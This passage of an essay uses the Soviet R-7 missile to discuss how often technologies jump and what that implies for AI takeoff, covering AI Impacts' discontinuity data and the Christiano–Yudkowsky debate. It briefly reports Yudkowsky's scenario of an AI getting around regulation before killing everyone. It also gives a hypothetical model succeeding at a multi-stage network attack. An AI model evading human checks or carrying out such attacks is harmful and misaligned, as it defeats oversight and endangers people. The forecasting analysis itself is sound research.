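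Sergei Korolev, who later led the design of the R-7, took the opposite view. In 1949, before the Soviet army had even adopted its copy of the V-2, he completed a design study for a missile with a range of 3,000 kilometres. He wrote that this missile alone would not justify the expense, and that the next stage would be a missile with a range of about 8,000 kilometres. The Soviet government approved the R-7 in May 1954.

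By then American experts had also changed their minds. In February 1954 the Teapot Committee, a group of scientists and engineers chaired by the mathematician John von Neumann, advised the US Air Force that it could have a working ICBM in six to eight years if it gave the project high priority. Hydrogen bombs had made the task easier, because they were becoming light enough for a rocket and destroyed such a wide area that the missile could land miles off target and still destroy it. A year later a secret report on Soviet rocket progress by the government adviser James Killian led the United States to make the Atlas missile its highest-priority project, according to *1956 in spaceflight*. The first Atlas missiles entered service in the autumn of 1959, slightly ahead of the committee's estimate.

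These were forecasts of a weapon, and none was extrapolated from past Atlantic crossing speeds. Anyone who accepted the forecast range could have calculated the speed with the formula above. Grace's claim therefore holds for people with access to the missile programmes, but people who had only the public record of aircraft and ships would have had no warning.

### From a record to a usable weapon

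The R-7's first launch, on 15 May 1957, failed. Riabikov, Nedelin and colleagues (1957) told the Communist Party's Central Committee in *Report of V. M. Riabikov, M. I. Nedelin, K. N. Rudnev* that the rocket had stayed close to its planned path for 70 seconds, and that an automatic system had shut down the engines at 103 seconds because of faults on board.

The flight of 21 August went the full distance, but the dummy warhead broke up about ten kilometres above the target area in Kamchatka. The Space Review and RussianSpaceWeb both report the break-up, although *The first soviet intercontinental ballistic rocket R-7 launched*, from the Presidential Library, a Russian state institution, says the warhead hit its target precisely. RussianSpaceWeb also records that another warhead disintegrated during re-entry on 7 September. The speed that put the R-7 so far ahead of aircraft also made it hard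 for anything to survive re-entry. American engineers were further along with re-entry. In early August a Jupiter-C had carried a scale-model nose cone 1,200 miles, and they recovered it.

The Soviet news agency TASS announced the missile on 27 August without mentioning the failure. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the announcement went largely unnoticed in the West, though the New Zealand newspaper The Press reported it the next day in *RUSSIA CLAIMS NEW WEAPON* (1957). On 4 October a modified R-7 launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which did not have to survive re-entry.

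The warhead failures matter little for AI Impacts' record, because dating the first working missile a year or two later would shorten its lead by only that much. They matter more for judging what the Soviet Union could do with the missile in August 1957, since a missile that destroys its own warhead can't deliver a weapon.

The R-7 took about two more years to enter service, and it was a poor weapon even then. Preparing one for launch took up to 20 hours, according to New Space Economy, and its huge launch sites were impossible to hide from American spy planes. Grace calculated that ICBMs cut the time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from around 14 hours to 24 minutes, excluding preparation. Counting preparation, a bomber that was ready to take off could have arrived first. According to *R-7 Semyorka*, an improved version, the R-7A, served from 1960 to 1968, and the missile's typical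 error was 2.5 to 5 kilometres. Its successor, the R-16, first deployed in 1961, could not stay fuelled either. The Space Review describes how crews had to roll it out of a hangar, raise it and fuel it in the open, where it was vulnerable to attack.

The United States first flew an Atlas over its full range on 28 November 1958, fifteen months after the R-7's success. Air Force leaders in the 1940s had seen missiles as a supplement to bombers, not a replacement, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM*. The balance of forces was consistent with that view for several years, as American bombers on runways ready to take off at short notice outnumbered ICBMs on alert until April 1964.

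## What the case can say about AI takeoff

The R-7 is relevant to AI mainly as an example of how steady progress can end in a jump. It also adds one event to AI Impacts' estimate of how often technologies jump, but the estimate would hardly change without it.

### How often technologies jump

Forecasters use the term "base rate" for how often an event occurs in a set of past cases, which they call a reference class. AI Impacts' reference class is the 38 trends it studied. Twelve of them, or 32 per cent, contained at least one large, robust discontinuity, and ten events caused all of these discontinuities. On average, a trend had about 0.001 of them a year, and they accounted for 14 per cent of its total progress.

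A typical trend has about a 0.001 chance per year of a large, robust discontinuity, or about 2 per cent over the next twenty years. A forecaster who asks whether a particular milestone, such as human-level AI, will arrive through such a discontinuity should start from 14 per cent instead. Large, robust discontinuities made up only 1.4 per cent of new data points, but they were so large that they accounted for about 14 per cent of the progress.

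The yearly figure also depends on the method of averaging. AI Impacts averaged the rates of the individual trends. Dividing the total number of jumps by the total years in all the trends gives about 0.0002 jumps a year, a fifth of the AI Impacts figure, largely because some trends stretch back thousands of years with poor data. For technology in general, all these figures are at best a loose upper bound, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to jump.

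The ten events are also less independent than they look. Grace noted that four came from Atlantic speed trends: the telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the first non-stop flight in 1919 and the R-7. One event can also count in several trends. The 1919 flight set records for carrying both passengers and weapons, and the Pyramid of Djoser counts in three trends for the height of structures. If the R-7 were only a moderate discontinuity, as the exponential trend suggests, the ten events would become nine. The 32 per cent would stay the same, because the 1919 flight already puts the R-7's trend among the twelve.

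What a trend measures seems to matter more than any single event. AI Impacts separated features, which are good to have but not the main purpose of a technology, from performance, which roughly is that purpose. A weapon's speed across the Atlantic is a product feature. The table includes discontinuities that were not robust.

| What the trend measures | Trends | With any discontinuity | With a large one |
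|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A technical feature | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| The performance of a product | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Anything else | 8 | 1 | 1 |

On this evidence, a jump in some particular ability of AI is more likely than a jump in its overall usefulness. But six performance trends is a small sample, and Grace had only three trends that measured overall value. None of the three had a discontinuity, but they were especially hard to measure.

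Discontinuities were also more common in trends without a consistent shape. All ten trends that looked linear at some points and exponential at others had discontinuities, while the 20 trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have one. Some of the jumps may therefore reflect uncertainty about the curve, as with the R-7, whose lead is 524 or 28 years depending on the curve used.

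If AI progress did jump, faster progress might follow. Grace found a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that needed checking.

### Grace's change of mind

AI Impacts had once thought jumps were much rarer. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, its earlier review of the arguments, found no convincing reason to expect a large jump in AI beyond the "extremely low base rate for all technologies". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match humans across a wide range of tasks.) At the time, AI Impacts had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years.

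By 2020 Grace thought jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not that common. Many suggested cases had turned out to be smooth, so good examples were hard to find, and she had taken this as a sign that few existed. Later the researchers received better suggestions and found many jumps where they had not particularly been looking. She concluded that their deliberate searches had not been very effective. With the more systematic method, they also found jumps that nobody would have noticed by eye, but she was unsure how much those mattered.

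Her change of mind affects both the base rate and several replies in the earlier review that rely on jumps being rare. One of these is the reply to the argument most similar to the missile case.

### Uneven skills and thresholds

To replace a human at a task, a machine has to be good enough at every part of it. By the time its weakest ability reaches that level, its strongest may be far better than needed. AI Impacts calls this the argument from uneven skills. In its example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough to drive in all circumstances, they might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when the cars become common.

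The first ICBM fits the review's argument well, though the review does not mention ICBMs. A missile could not replace a bomber on an Atlantic crossing until it had enough range, and by then it was many times as fast as the bomber.

AI Impacts replied that uneven skills cannot cause large jumps very often, because one kind of system often replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. It added that a new technology can usually help people before it replaces them. Drivers already navigate by computer, for example, so self-driving cars will not bring a sudden improvement in navigation. But it conceded that some abilities cannot be shared this way, since a human driver cannot use the speed of a computer that is fast but cannot drive safely.

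AI Impacts considered the argument answered unless there were special reasons for it to apply to AI, or the researchers had missed similar jumps elsewhere. The Atlantic record contains at least two such jumps, the 1919 flight and the R-7. The telegraph is arguably another, since people were sending telegrams over land before anyone laid a working cable across the ocean. The same mechanism may therefore account for four of the ten large, robust events. Speed is also hard to transfer from one vehicle to another. The V-2 was very fast, but its speed did not help bombers cross the Atlantic sooner.

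This weakens the reply without refuting it. All four events involve the same ocean, and nobody has counted how many replacements happened without a jump. AI Impacts' own data include some, such as optical fibre, which replaced copper in transatlantic cables with no discontinuity of more than ten years in their total capacity. Jet-propelled cars also took over the land speed record without such a discontinuity, when the researchers treated all the records as one linear trend. A new technology that crosses a threshold causes a large jump only if it is already far ahead of the old one at that point. Grace asked in 2020 whether this was a common pattern and left the question open.

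AI Impacts also considered whether a technology could suddenly become much more valuable by crossing a threshold, as when gradually improving boats can first reach the next island. It argued that performance might jump at such a threshold, but that value for money would not. If a gun became a hundred times as useful once its bullets travelled faster than 500 metres a second, manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make one, so buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price. AI Impacts had little evidence for this beyond nuclear weapons, which hugely increased explosive power per unit of weight without clearly making explosions cheaper.

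The R-7 also supports that reply. It was far faster than any bomber but a poor weapon in other respects, so a jump in one ability need not bring a matching jump in usefulness. That is less reassuring when the ability is dangerous in itself, such as breaking into computer networks.

It is harder to say what the Atlantic would correspond to in AI. One candidate is the point where machines become slightly better than people. AI Impacts doubted that this would act as a threshold the way the fixed distance to a missile's target does, because people vary in skill and a machine's advantage varies from task to task. A closer match would be a job that a machine has to finish entirely alone, because nobody could then make up for its weakest ability.

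### Christiano and Yudkowsky on precursors

In September 2021 Paul Christiano, a co-founder of AI Impacts, and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online how suddenly AI would become powerful. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Christiano as taking up the position of Robin Hanson, an economist who argued against Yudkowsky in 2008 that progress would be gradual. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky cited ICBMs in the 2021 debate, but their examples included the Wright brothers' aircraft, the first nuclear reactor and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go.

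In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano wrote that he expected a slow takeoff, which he defined as one where the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. Even that would be fast by recent standards, since doubling in four years means growing by 19 per cent a year, and the world economy grew by 3 or 4 per cent in most years of the 2010s.

He argued that before any AI can transform the world, a slightly worse one will be able to do almost the same things. That system would be worth a lot of money, so somebody would build and sell it first. He expected large leaps mainly in small fields. The Wright brothers could get ahead because early aircraft were worth so little that few people were working on them. As investment in AI grew, he expected progress to come increasingly from many small improvements.

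Yudkowsky agreed that there would be precursors but thought they might have very little effect. He compared AI to a nuclear pile, in which the outcome depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. Two piles of almost identical design could have averages of 0.999 and 1.001. After 10,000 rounds, the reaction in the first would have shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while the reaction in the second would have grown about 22,000-fold.

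He also argued that after a breakthrough, people can always find earlier systems that seem to foreshadow it. Smooth economic growth would not reassure him either, because he expected regulation and slow adoption to limit AI's effect on the economy until a system was powerful enough to get around them. He thought that point could come just before the system killed everyone.

The history of missiles fits parts of both arguments. Christiano's view fits the rockets, which had useful precursors and improved fairly smoothly. Yudkowsky's view fits the Atlantic record, which reflected none of that progress until a missile had enough range to cross the ocean. The case does not settle their disagreement, but it shows that progress in one technology can look smooth to people who follow its precursors and sudden to people who follow only the record it eventually breaks.

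### Whether past technologies are a fair comparison

Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach. He gave little weight to base rates and thought AGI would have little in common with earlier cases such as aircraft manufacturing. His colleague Rob Bensinger gave the example of someone in 1800 who learned that new physics would one day make it possible to destroy a city with a single bomb. Bensinger argued that even rough physical reasoning would be more useful than the history of boats and buildings for judging whether the bomb might also destroy the Earth.

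Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended starting from base rates. In his example, a stranger called Alice probably doesn't have a fake skeleton hidden in her house, because most people don't. Learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween would be a good reason to change that estimate. Entirely new physics would be a good reason to depart from the base rate for the bomb, but Shah saw nothing comparable in AI.

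The R-7 supports Bensinger on one point, since an observer could have worked out the speed of an ocean-crossing missile from physics but not from the record of ships and aircraft. But predicting the date required the trend in missile range rather than physics, so history was still useful to an observer who chose the right trend.

Another participant had looked at 50 technologies and judged that 12 had, or might have had, a big discontinuity. Shah questioned several of these but thought 24 per cent was a reasonable estimate of the chance of a jump at some point in a field's history. He put the chance of a jump just as AI reaches human level much lower. He also thought sixty years of research had probably used up many of the easy gains in AI, and he knew of nothing that should cause a jump. His point about timing seriously limits how far the 32 per cent figure applies to AI, because that figure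 includes jumps anywhere in the part of a trend that AI Impacts studied.

Reviewers of Grace's results on LessWrong later disagreed about the value of more such research. One had remembered the study as showing that discontinuities barely happen, and was surprised on rereading it by how many there were. The same reviewer thought research on past trends had already provided most of the evidence it could about when advanced AI will arrive. Another commenter, who specialised in the subject, thought hardly anyone had studied it and wanted more people to do so.

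### Smooth indices and sudden passes

Only two of Grace's trends came from AI itself, and neither contained a discontinuity of more than ten years. Chess programs improved so evenly that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stood out. AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, was also a few years ahead of its trend, though the trend before it covered just two years.

Researchers can now combine many tests into one index. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed AI models and tests on a single scale of capability and difficulty. A common formula for such a scale is

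score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and s is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. As s(C − D) rises from −4 to 4, the score climbs from 2 per cent to 98 per cent. If s is large, a small gain in capability is enough to do this. A steady rise in the index is therefore compatible with sudden success on a particular test.

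Ho and colleagues also estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a model can reach the same capability a year later with a sixth of the computing power. At that rate, a ten-year discontinuity would require a sudden improvement of about 60 million times. A 35-fold improvement, as large as the R-7's gain over the Constellation, would equal only about two years of progress. AI Impacts would not count that as a discontinuity, although a two-year lead could matter a great deal in AI. Its base rates are therefore little help in estimating the likelihood of jumps of months or a few years, which matter most in a field moving this fast.

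An average rate of improvement does not show whether the gains arrived evenly or in a few large steps. Even steady gains can look abrupt on a pass-or-fail test. An attack on a company's computer network, for example, can fail at any stage. Suppose an attack has 30 stages and a model gets through each of them 80 per cent of the time. It will complete the whole attack about once in 800 attempts. If it gradually improves to 99 per cent at each stage, it will succeed about three times in four.

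AI Impacts' method cannot measure such a jump in years of earlier progress, because a success rate that starts at zero has no earlier trend for comparison. Success rates at each stage of the attack would be more informative, because they could show whether the models' skills had improved steadily, much as the ranges of the V-2 and its successors did for missiles.
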